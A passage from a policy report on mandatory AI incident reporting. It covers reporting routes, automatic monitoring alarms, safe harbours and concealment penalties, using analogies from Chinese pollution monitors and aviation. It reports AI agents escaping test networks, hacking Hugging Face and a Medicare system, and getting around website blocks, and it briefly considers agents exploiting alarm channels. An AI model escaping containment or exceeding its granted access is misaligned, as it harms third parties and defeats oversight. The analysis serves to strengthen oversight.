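Australia has gone furthest towards a behaviour trigger. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government had accepted all 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach. They include requiring AI companies to report "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents", according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that can test models itself and penalise companies. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament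 that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary.

On a plain reading, those words cover all three incidents, including the wiki incident, which OpenAI classed as misalignment. They would also cover many odd but harmless events, so the bill's usefulness will depend largely on how it defines them and whether it sorts events by urgency. The government intends to introduce the bill in 2027.

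California published its own recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes to expand incident reporting but does not specify a new trigger or deadline. It would also require independent testing throughout development, let the state order an emergency shutdown, and have the state rather than the companies set baseline safety standards. Testing during development would address one gap that the Hugging Face attack revealed.

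Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They treat how to sort that information as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. If California keeps its present definition of a reportable incident, the government will have very little to sort. None of the three incidents examined here had to be reported to the Office of Emergency Services, which from January 2027 must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

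## Choosing who sends a report and who receives it

Even when the law clearly covers an incident, the report may never reach someone who could act on it. The risk depends on who sends the report, how many people can hold it up, and whether the officials who receive it would also rather keep the incident quiet.

### Four possible routes

The engineer in the invented example, who found a break-in in the weekend's logs, could get the news to a regulator in several ways.

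An engineer's incident report usually goes through her manager, the legal department, the communications office and, in a large company, an executive who signs it. These people correct mistakes, add facts the engineer couldn't see, and give the regulator one account for which the company is responsible, but any of them can also stop the report.

The law could instead let any employee report directly to the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, technicians and others, according to Wei and Heim. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, California's reporting portal accepts confidential reports from members of the public as well as from developers. The drawback is that one employee may misread an event or have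 a grudge, so the regulator has more to check.

The company could also send one report to several recipients at once, such as the AI regulator, the national cyber security agency and the owner of the server. No single recipient could then conceal the report, though people inside the company could still stop it from being sent.

With automatic transmission, the company's monitoring software sends a record to the regulator at the same time as it alerts staff, so nobody has to decide to report.

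| Route | Gatekeepers inside the company | Who could still stop the report | How that would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management chain to one regulator | Four | Any of the four, or the regulator | Hardly at all, unless an auditor compares the company's records with its filings |
| Any employee to the regulator | None | The employee, for fear of retaliation; managers who limit access to the logs; the regulator | If one employee does write, the regulator has her report and none from the company |
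| Company to several recipients | Four | Any of the four | Not at all if it stops inside the company; recipients can check on one another once it arrives |
| Automatic transmission | None | Whoever configures the monitor or controls what it can see; the regulator | A gap in the signals, or records that don't match other evidence |

### How gatekeepers add up

Suppose a report of bad news must go through four gatekeepers, each of whom independently passes it on with a probability of 0.8. About 41 percent of reports arrive (0.8⁴). Adding a second route with four different gatekeepers raises this to about 65 percent, because each route fails 59 percent of the time and both fail together about 35 percent of the time (0.59 × 0.59).

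The next table repeats the calculation for more and less reliable gatekeepers.

| Chance that each gatekeeper passes the report | One gatekeeper | Four gatekeepers | Two independent routes of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 12% |

Cutting a chain from four people to one helps more than adding a second chain, unless the gatekeepers are very reliable. The last row probably best matches a serious incident, because people are more tempted to hold back the worst news.

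Extra recipients don't help with reports that never leave the company. If each recipient independently has an 80 percent chance of acting on a report, going from one recipient to three raises the chance that at least one acts from 80 to 99 percent. But if only 41 percent of reports leave the company, the share of all reports that lead to action rises only from 33 to 41 percent.

The figure of 65 percent also assumes that the two routes are independent, which they are not if the people on both answer to the same boss. For example, a company's legal department and its safety team might each be able to send reports, but both answer to the chief executive. If the chief executive wants one incident in five kept quiet, and everyone obeys but passes on the rest, each gatekeeper still passes 80 percent of reports, and so does each route as a whole. The second route adds nothing because both routes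 stop the same reports, which are the ones the chief executive most wanted to hide.

Most organisations fall between these extremes. In Wuhan, the same local leaders had power over the hospitals, the disease control centres and the city's health commission, although these looked like separate bodies. A designer can test whether reporting routes are independent by asking who decides the budgets and promotions of the people on each route.

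Reporting routes that are truly separate can add a lot of information. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7 percent of the reports and add details to another 7 percent. Few people have a reason to hide such a collision, though, so AI regulators should not expect as high a reporting rate.

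### China's switch to automatic air monitors

China's direct reporting network for diseases bypassed the intermediate levels of government, but a hospital employee still had to enter each case. For air pollution, China also removed the need for an employee to enter the data.

City environmental bureaus in China used to collect pollution readings and submit them to the central government without validation. Clean air counted in local officials' evaluations, so they had a reason to leave out the dirtiest hours or record lower numbers. The central government then made cities connect their monitors to a national system, with deadlines in January 2013 and January 2014. The system sent readings to Beijing in real time, compared nearby stations automatically and published the results every hour.

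Greenstone, He and colleagues examined 654 air pollution monitoring stations in 123 cities in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (2020). They compared readings just before and just after the day each city automated its monitoring, a method called regression discontinuity. The air should not change on that day, so a sudden jump points to false figures beforehand. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, which is 35 percent of the average level after the switch.

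Other explanations don't fit well. The equipment that measured PM10 stayed the same. Satellite measurements and the monitors at American consulates showed no jump. The jump was even bigger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the official deadline, so it's unlikely to have come from officials choosing a convenient date for the switch.

The pattern also fits the officials' incentives. PM10 nearly always determined the index by which the central government judged a city. Reported nitrogen dioxide, which mattered less, rose by only 6 percent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Of 74 cities with good enough data to examine individually, 33 had a statistically significant jump. Poorer and dirtier cities had under-reported more. Greenstone and colleagues found no clear link between under-reporting and the share of a city's civil servants convicted of corruption, which suggests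 that ordinary officials under pressure did much of the under-reporting.

The study cannot separate the effect of automatic transmission from the effects of station comparisons and hourly publication, because all three began together. It is still the best evidence that removing officials' control over reports can quickly reveal a lot of bad news.

#### What officials could still manipulate

Officials could no longer easily change the numbers, so some changed the air that reached the sensors by having trucks spray water near them. In Xi'an, according to a case summary on InforMEA, an environmental law portal, a man got a station's key while the station was being moved and memorised the password to its monitors. He and others then stuffed the sampling machines with cotton yarn and deleted the surveillance footage. The national monitoring centre noticed that the station's figures were oddly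 low. One evening the station's PM10 reading fell by 41 percent while readings at nearby stations rose by an average of 14 percent. A court sent five people to prison for 15 to 22 months. Even so, after a later water-truck case, the environment ministry admitted that officials who interfered with monitors did not face effective punishment (Li 2018, *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data*).

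In 2016 the central government put six outside firms in charge of the stations and paid them itself. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that city governments got around this too, when they began giving other contracts to the firms that monitored them. The probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5 percent, but only in cities whose leaders were young enough to hope for promotion. According to the paper's slides, reported fine particles fell 6 percent after these contracts, while satellites showed no change. In those cities, this undid roughly 65 to 130 percent of any improvement from bringing in the firms.

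Local governments also made real improvements, but partly where Beijing measured pollution. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that pollution fell by 3.2 percent near automatic monitors compared with areas farther away. *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) is more positive, finding that real-time monitoring led officials to enforce pollution rules more often and reduced pollution overall, especially where the data were hard to manipulate.

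American officials may manipulate monitoring in similar ways. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that stopped sampling when pollution was expected to be high. One in Jersey City took 33 percent fewer samples on days with a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters of monitors with suspicious gaps in 14 metropolitan areas. A regulator that receives automatic records should therefore require the sender to explain any missing data.

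### What an AI developer could send automatically

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommended that governments explore automatic collection of technical data about incidents.

| Record | When the software sends it | What it contains | Possible effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment alarm | An agent in a closed test reaches an outside network or uses a password nobody gave it | Time, test and type of alarm | If the alert of 27 June had qualified, an outsider could have asked OpenAI why the test continued |
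| Halted run | Staff or software stop a test or training run, or restart it | Time, a one-line reason and who approved the restart | A regulator would have seen tests restart on 7 July, two days after OpenAI opened a security incident |
| Notice to a third party | An agent gets around a block on someone else's website | Website, time and a telephone number | Services Australia could have heard about the Medicare breach in June |

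The last entry depends on a monitor recognising the breach, but OpenAI found it only by searching old records. In May, a team of people, not an alarm, detected agents reaching the internet. Automatic transmission sends only what the software detects, so it has to supplement reports from people.

#### Trade secrets

Developers may object that the records would reveal their trade secrets, but a report of a containment alarm doesn't need to include a model's weights, its training data or the text of the test. Reports of halted runs are more sensitive, because a rival or an investor could learn from them that a new model was in trouble. The regulator should keep those reports confidential for some time.

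If a log is too sensitive to send, the developer could instead send a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code, so an auditor who obtains the log months afterwards can compute the code again and check that nobody has edited the log since. The hash doesn't prove that the log was complete when the developer computed it.

#### Security

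A database of alarms from every leading developer would attract spies and criminals, especially if it described unrepaired flaws. The automatic record should therefore leave out how the agent got in. An agent might also exploit the connection that carries alarms out of a closed test network. Hardware that only lets data flow out stops commands from coming back in, and a fixed format with no free text limits what an agent can send. The alarm should also run on a machine that the agent cannot reach.

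#### False alarms

Most alarms will be harmless. If a developer's monitors raise 1,000 a month and 990 are harmless, a small agency can't investigate them all and doesn't need to. The developer could close each alarm with a short explanation, and the regulator could review only the alarms still open after 72 hours and a random sample of 50 from the rest.

Developers may make their monitors less sensitive if every alarm goes to a regulator. Officials in China had a similar reason to interfere with sensors. The rules should therefore require monitors to cover a minimum share of agent activity, and should penalise unexplained gaps rather than large numbers of alarms. An outside firm could run the monitors, but the Chinese experience suggests that the rules should bar it from doing other work for the developer.

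### When the recipient would rather keep quiet

Government officials who receive a report may not act on it, for example because they also have a duty to promote the industry they oversee. The US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The US government could create a similar conflict for AI. In October, a new White House task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force chose Emil Michael, an under secretary at the War Department, to design the process. Michael's department has the expertise to understand the reports and can protect them from foreign spies. But it wants AI for military use, so its officials may be reluctant to publicise failures. The day after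 the announcement, three federal agencies published practices for dealing with incidents during training, but these are voluntary.

National security secrecy is often justified, since a detailed report can show an enemy how to repeat an attack. But secrecy can also hide embarrassing facts, and outsiders can't tell which reason applies. If officials classify a report, even the company whose server an AI agent entered may not learn how the agent got in.

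A government that hosts AI companies may also be reluctant to embarrass them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes California as home to many of the leading AI companies and calls for policy that promotes innovation as well as safety. Those aims are usually compatible, but they conflict when an official has to decide whether to announce that an important local employer has lost control of a model.

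The wording of California's law supports the state's finding that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, so the finding is not evidence of such a conflict. The EU did receive a report of the attack, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. Much therefore still depends on what the recipient chooses to do.

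#### What California must publish

SB 53 leaves much to the discretion of the Office of Emergency Services. The text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal website, contains these rules:

- The office must review reports from developers. It "may" review reports from the public.
- The office or the state's Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Neither has to, and both must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.
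- Nobody can obtain the reports under California's public records law.
- The annual summary that begins in 2027 goes to the legislature and the governor. It covers only incidents that the office has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form, and must leave out anything that would compromise the same four interests.

Confidentiality helps because companies write more candidly when they don't expect their reports to be published, and a public account of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. But very few companies train models large enough to fall under the law. Almost any detail could identify one of them, so the annual summary may contain little more than a count of incidents. If a member of the public reports an incident and the office never reviews it, the count won't include it.

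These reporting provisions also don't require the office to warn the victim of an attack. A stricter set of duties for the recipient might look like this:

1. Send a numbered receipt within one working day, so that the sender can prove when the report arrived.
2. Make sure within 72 hours that any affected outsider has heard about the incident.
3. Publish every three months how many reports it received, reviewed and passed on, even if the answer is none.
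4. Publish a summary of each incident after 90 days, unless a named official explains in writing why it must wait and until when.
5. Open all its files to an auditor who answers to the legislature.

The quarterly count would reveal no trade secrets. It would also have helped answer the question California's lawmakers raised in August 2026, when they could not tell whether any company was complying with the law.

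### One agency or several

A single agency is simpler than several. Developers know where to send reports, expert staff work in one place, and analysts there can see when three companies have had the same failure. Fragmented systems lose these advantages. Dixon and Frase found that fragmented reporting in American health care had produced inconsistent data that nobody could properly compare.

AI reporting in the United States is also heading towards fragmentation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have each passed. The federal process would be in addition to these.

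The main argument for sending reports to several agencies is that no single office can then suppress one. This works only if the agencies don't all answer to the same person. The War Department and the three federal agencies that published the October practices all answer to the president, so sending a report to all of them may protect it no better than sending it to one. California's Office of Emergency Services is part of the governor's office, but voters elect the Attorney General separately. SB 53 already lets both handle reports, so requiring every report to go to both at once would be a small but useful change.

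Another clause of SB 53 could have the opposite effect. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to or stricter than California's reporting rules. A developer can then comply by following the federal rules, even if they don't require a report to California. This would save developers from reporting the same incident twice, but the state might receive no reports, leaving one recipient instead of two that answer to different governments. California could avoid this by designating only federal rules under which the state receives a copy.

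Dixon and Frase propose one set of minimum requirements that many agencies can use and adapt. If reports also went to several agencies at once, developers would have one form to fill in, and no single agency could bury the report. In Australia, the AI Safety Institute heard about OpenAI's email eight days after Services Australia opened it. Simultaneous delivery would have removed that delay. The rules would still have to name one agency to lead the response, because when several offices receive the same warning, each may assume another is dealing with it.

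### Reporting across borders

An AI agent can enter a server in another country within seconds, but a report sent through governments has to leave the company, pass the national regulator and then pass whoever handles relations with the other country. If there are four gatekeepers in the company and two in the government, and each has a 0.8 chance of letting a report through, only 26 percent of reports would arrive.

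In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel of this kind. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "SI", for super intelligence. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The announcements leave the main design questions open, including which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

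The channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an American company's agent shut down part of a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials would want to know quickly whether this was an accident or an attack, and American officials would have a strong reason to tell them. The incentive would be much weaker if an agent escaped its test network but reached nothing in China, because reporting the escape would mean admitting a failure to a rival that might never find out. The channel is therefore likely to carry reports of incidents that the other side has noticed or soon will, and very few reports of near misses.

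The two governments could make it harder for either side to stay silent by agreeing on a list of reportable events and a deadline, in hours, for reporting them. Each side could also have the right to ask about an incident and receive an answer. Regular test calls would show whether anyone picks up.

Countries can also report to an international body instead of to each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency has separate reporting systems for nuclear power plants, fuel cycle facilities and research reactors, according to Wei and Heim. Such a body can pool experience from many countries without requiring rivals to share information directly. If it can act on unofficial reports, as the World Health Organization can with diseases, it depends less on each government's honesty.

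The quickest way to warn the victim of an attack is for the developer to tell the affected organisation directly and send copies to the authorities in both countries. Anthropic did something close to this within the United States, although the victim was a government department. During tests in May and August, one of its models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, and Hoefer writes that the company reported this to the government. OpenAI also wrote directly to Services Australia, but late and to an inbox that staff checked once a day. Countries that want such warnings need to publish a contact point where somebody answers at any hour.

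## Making disclosure cheaper than silence

Clear triggers and short reporting routes make incidents easier to report, but a developer may still conclude that it is better off saying nothing. A regulator can influence that choice by changing the consequences of disclosure and silence. Simple algebra gives a rough estimate of how large those changes have to be.

### When reporting is the cheaper choice

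Suppose a developer has had an incident that nobody outside knows about, and it wants only to minimise its costs. Its choice depends on three quantities:

- *C* is the cost of disclosing the incident, including fines, lawsuits, lost customers and a delayed release.
- *q* is the exposure probability, the chance that the incident becomes known even if the developer stays silent.
- *S* is the extra penalty for concealment, which the developer pays on top of *C* if the incident comes out.

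A developer that reports an incident always pays a cost *C*. One that stays silent pays *C* plus a concealment penalty *S* if the incident is discovered, and nothing otherwise. If the probability of discovery is *q*, the expected cost of silence is *q*(*C* + *S*). Reporting is cheaper when *q*(*C* + *S*) > *C*, which is equivalent to *S* > *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If disclosure would cost $50 million and concealment has a 20 percent chance of being exposed, the penalty for concealment has to exceed $200 million (50 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2). The table gives the threshold for other probabilities.

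| Exposure probability | Concealment penalty needed if disclosure costs $50 million |
|---|---|
| 5% | $950 million |
| 20% | $200 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 80% | $12.5 million |
| 98% | About $1 million |

California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. At that amount, the developer in the example would report only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 98 percent. If it put the chance at 20 percent, it would report only incidents that cost less than $250,000 to disclose, and legal fees alone might exceed that. A cover-up that included false statements could count as several violations, but it would take at least 200 to reach $200 million.

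New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for providers of general-purpose models, up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, which would make it worth reporting the $50 million incident even if the chance of exposure was only 8 percent. However, a developer that doesn't expect the maximum fine will use a lower figure for *S*.

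#### What the formula leaves out

The people who decide whether to report an incident can have private stakes that differ from the company's. Suppose that a report would cost a manager her $1 million bonus. She plans to leave in two years and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the incident will come out before then. By the same formula, reporting would be worthwhile for her only if the personal penalty for being caught hiding the incident were more than $19 million. No regulator will fine a middle manager that much, so it's more practical for the company to make sure that a report doesn't cost her the bonus.

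The formula also treats each incident in isolation, whereas a developer deals with the same regulator for years. A record of honest reports may earn the developer some trust, and one discovered lie could bring closer inspection of everything else it does. But repeated dealings can also favour silence, because reporting one incident invites questions about others. A developer with a dozen unreported incidents therefore has more reason to hide any one of them than a developer with only one.

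The exposure probability also changes over time. A developer can stay silent, watch for signs that someone has noticed, and report just before the news breaks. *C* may grow with delay too, because a victim who learns early can limit the damage. This growth makes prompt reporting more attractive than the formula implies, at least when the developer expects to pay for the damage.

### Why a discount is better than full immunity

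*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how much leniency a regulator should offer. Suppose inspectors find one incident in five and fine the company responsible $100 million. A developer that conceals an incident then faces an expected fine of $20 million. If the regulator offers a fine of $20 million, or slightly less, to any developer that reports its own incident, reporting costs no more than silence. Developers still expect to pay about $20 million per incident, so they have about as much reason as before to prevent incidents. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating the developers that report.

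With full immunity, the expected fine would fall from $20 million to zero. Developers would report just as readily, but they would have less reason to be careful. In theory, the discount should therefore be just large enough to make reporting worthwhile. If the full fine is *F*, the reporter should pay about *qF*.

The same theory shows that self-reporting can't replace inspections. If inspectors never found anything, no developer would accept even a small fine for reporting. Inspectors can, however, concentrate on the developers that have reported nothing. If they overlook half of the incidents they examine, the expected fine in the example falls to $10 million, and the fine for self-reporting has to fall with it. This is a concern for AI because the evidence may be a few lines in millions of pages of logs.

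Kaplow and Shavell gave three reasons why some people stay silent even when reporting themselves would reduce their punishment: the reduction is too small; they underestimate the risk of punishment or don't know that they have done anything reportable; or they know that their own case is unlikely to come to light. They also observed that the reductions on offer are often modest, even where people who stay silent are far from certain to be punished.

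For AI developers, the bigger difficulty is that a regulator controls only part of *C*. Suppose fines account for $10 million of the $50 million cost of disclosure, and lost customers and private lawsuits account for the rest. If the regulator waives the whole fine for developers that report, it still needs a concealment penalty of $150 million at an exposure probability of 20 percent, down from $200 million.

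### What aviation's safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a legal promise that a timely and honest report will reduce or remove certain penalties. The best-known example is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. The FAA, which regulates flying in the United States, had first tried to collect such reports itself, but it was also the agency that punished pilots. NASA cannot punish them. Its staff read each report, remove the names and publish the lessons.

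Under federal rules, the FAA may not use these reports as evidence against the person who filed them. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
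- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the past five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days.

NASA passes on reports about crimes and accidents with the names attached, so the promise of confidentiality mainly covers honest mistakes that hurt nobody. These are also the events the FAA would have the most trouble finding on its own.

EU Regulation 376/2014 combines protection with a duty to report. Pilots, air traffic controllers and engineers must report listed events within 72 hours. Governments may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they learned of only through such a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

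Both systems protect individuals. A pilot who reports a mistake was usually on board when it happened and so has a strong reason to want it fixed, whereas a developer may profit from continuing a risky test. The FAA has a separate programme for airlines. It replaces the fine with a letter if the airline reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and fixes the cause.

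The airline programme has failed at least once. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It kept flying the aircraft for days afterwards, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure despite knowing this. The case became public only after two FAA inspectors complained. The agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million. The official responsible for checking did not enforce the programme's conditions, so leniency protected a company that had not stopped the violation.

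#### A safe harbour for AI developers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, recommends a similar division for AI. Disclosure of severe incidents would be mandatory, as it is for serious cyberattacks on companies listed in the United States. For other events, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, would run a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's. NIST is a sensible choice because, like NASA, it does not punish companies.

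Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation, because so few companies train the most advanced models. NIST could combine several developers' reports into one account of a common failure, or wait a few months before publishing.

Confidentiality lowers *C* differently from leniency, because it can reduce the harm a developer suffers when rivals, customers and the press react to an incident. But outsiders can't use information they never receive, and a confidential report doesn't warn the people a developer might harm next. Confidentiality should therefore cover the detailed analysis of an incident, but the people affected should still hear about it.

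Insurance could also give developers a financial reason to disclose incidents. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a detailed forensic report before paying a major claim. To recover its losses, a developer would then have to tell at least one outsider what happened. This works only if developers can buy such cover, and insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer might also prefer to keep the report to itself, so the regulator would need a right to see it.

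### Penalties for staying silent

Older laws often treat failing to report as a separate offence. Kaplow and Shavell mention American rules on hazardous substances under which a company that fails to report a release can be fined and its staff imprisoned, in addition to any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws similarly make it a crime to drive away from a crash, whatever the driver may owe for the damage.

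This separation matters because a tougher penalty for the incident itself can make silence more attractive. In the first example, raising the cost of disclosure from $50 million to $150 million would raise the required concealment penalty from $200 million to $600 million. The tougher penalty gives developers a stronger reason to prevent incidents, but a regulator who raises it has to raise *S* as well.

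Fines for concealment should also grow with the size of the company, for example as a percentage of turnover, because a fixed sum that would bankrupt a small laboratory may be a minor expense for a large one.

#### Personal liability

Personal liability can influence a manager whose interests differ from the company's. In June 2026 Florida sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company had hidden ChatGPT's risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The suit was not over an unreported agent incident.

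Executives should be personally liable only for knowingly concealing an incident or signing a false statement about it, because liability for every incident would give them another reason to hide one. This rule still gives them a reason to stay ignorant, so the law should also make them responsible for having a working system that brings incidents to their attention. Employees who report incidents also need protection.

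#### Less protection for late reports

A safe harbour without a deadline lets a developer wait until exposure looks certain and then claim the discount. Kaplow and Shavell's theory suggests that the discount should shrink as the authorities gather evidence. The next table applies their rule to a $100 million fine, using invented probabilities.

| When the developer reports | Chance that the incident would have come out anyway | Highest fine at which reporting still pays |
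|---|---|---|
| Before anyone outside suspects anything | 10% | $10 million |
| After a victim has found an intrusion but not its source | 60% | $60 million |
| After the victim has traced it to the developer | 95% | $95 million |

In practice, a regulator can't estimate how likely exposure is for every incident. Basing discounts on such estimates would also reward poor record-keeping, because a developer with poor logs is harder to catch and would get a bigger discount. It is better to publish fixed discounts in advance, based on the date of the report and on who already knew about the incident, and to give no discount to a developer that has altered its records.

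Raising the exposure probability is the most effective change. In the first example, halving the cost of disclosure reduces the necessary concealment penalty from $200 million to $100 million, while doubling the exposure probability to 40 percent reduces it to $75 million. Raising the probability requires giving outsiders ways to detect incidents without the developer's help.

### Evidence that punishing bad news suppresses it

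The formula assumes that people with bad news respond to incentives. Studies of governments suggest that they do, though most of the evidence is indirect because nobody can count concealed events.

In 2004 China began to give each province annual ceilings for several kinds of accidental death. Officials whose province exceeded a ceiling could lose their chance of promotion. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the reported deaths with the ceilings in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017). In every category of death, they found sharply fewer totals just above the ceiling than just below it. Accurate totals should have been about equally common on both sides, since no province can control its exact number of traffic accidents.

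This is strong evidence that officials adjusted figures near the limit. The policy may still have partly worked, since reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials incentives to improve safety, and some of that fall may have been real. But a regulator who ranked AI developers by the number of incidents they reported, or suspended a licence after the tenth reported incident, would create a similar ceiling.

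#### Meningitis and the pilgrimage to Mecca

A study of meningitis in Africa tested the effects of both a punishment and a reward for reporting outbreaks. In 1987 the disease spread among pilgrims in Mecca, and from 1988 Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated, which cost $55, more than many could afford. Officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries known to have the disease, so a government that reported an outbreak could make the pilgrimage harder for its citizens. After another large outbreak in 1996, an international group began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show enough cases, so reporting now brought help.

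Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, examined whether 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases to the World Health Organization in each year from 1980 to 2002. Under the Saudi rules, the share of countries reporting fell by 5.0 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend, or between two and three countries a year. Once countries received vaccine for reporting, the share rose by 6.2 points a year relative to the same trend.

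The researchers used measles as a comparison because neither policy gave countries a reason to change how they reported it. Measles reporting did not change significantly. Adjusting for measles reporting reduced the estimated effect of the Saudi rules to 3.4 points a year, which was only marginally significant, while the effect of the vaccine supply was still 6.6 points. The evidence is therefore stronger for the reward than for the punishment.

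Reporting fell much less in the "meningitis belt", 21 countries where outbreaks are common. Nobody would have believed these countries if they had suddenly reported no cases. Outside the belt, where a report of no cases was plausible, many countries stopped reporting after 1988 and started again after 1996. The formula predicts this difference, because governments with a high exposure probability had little to gain from silence.

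Better vaccination might also have reduced real outbreaks after 1988, but then reporting should have fallen in the worst-affected countries too. The World Health Organization also introduced a standard meningitis reporting method at about the same time as the vaccine supply. That probably explains some of the later rise, but it should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that an observational study like this can't prove cause and effect.

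AI regulators could give developers something useful in return for a report, as happens with the vaccine supply. For instance, a government could send security engineers to help contain an incident, or give developers that report access to a shared file of other companies' failures. Neither benefit would outweigh the risk of a large lawsuit, but both would give developers more reason to report minor incidents early.

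#### Promises that others can break

Governments hide outbreaks partly because other countries may respond with trade and travel barriers that do little to stop the disease. *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017) explains why countries struggle to agree not to overreact. They would all benefit if outbreaks came to light quickly, but none can credibly promise to keep its borders open once it hears of an outbreak elsewhere. Worsnop's later study, *Concealing Disease*, used data on how promptly governments reported outbreaks from 1996 to 2014 and found that unwillingness to report, not just inability, contributed to delays.

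A lack of capacity can also hinder reporting. Field epidemiologists interviewed for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* named shortages of staff, laboratories and time as well as political and bureaucratic obstacles. Changing the incentives doesn't help a health office that can't test its samples. The chance that concealment will be exposed also seems to matter, since *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* found shorter reporting delays where people had internet access and a free press.

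Like governments, AI developers can't fully rely on promises of leniency. The office that receives an incident report can make such a promise, but it usually can't bind the attorney general, private plaintiffs, other states or foreign governments. OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face attack showed other developers roughly how many authorities might respond to an incident.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

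The consequences of disclosing an AI incident can go well beyond fines. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Fifteen states then demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, also said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

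California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, started an investigation after the attack, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks, and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has ruled on these allegations.

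The state wants a court order that would change OpenAI's practices, money returned to people who lost it, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The total depends on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million customers, each would owe $2.5 billion. A developer deciding whether to report an incident can't reliably estimate *C* across a range that wide.

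#### The case for leniency

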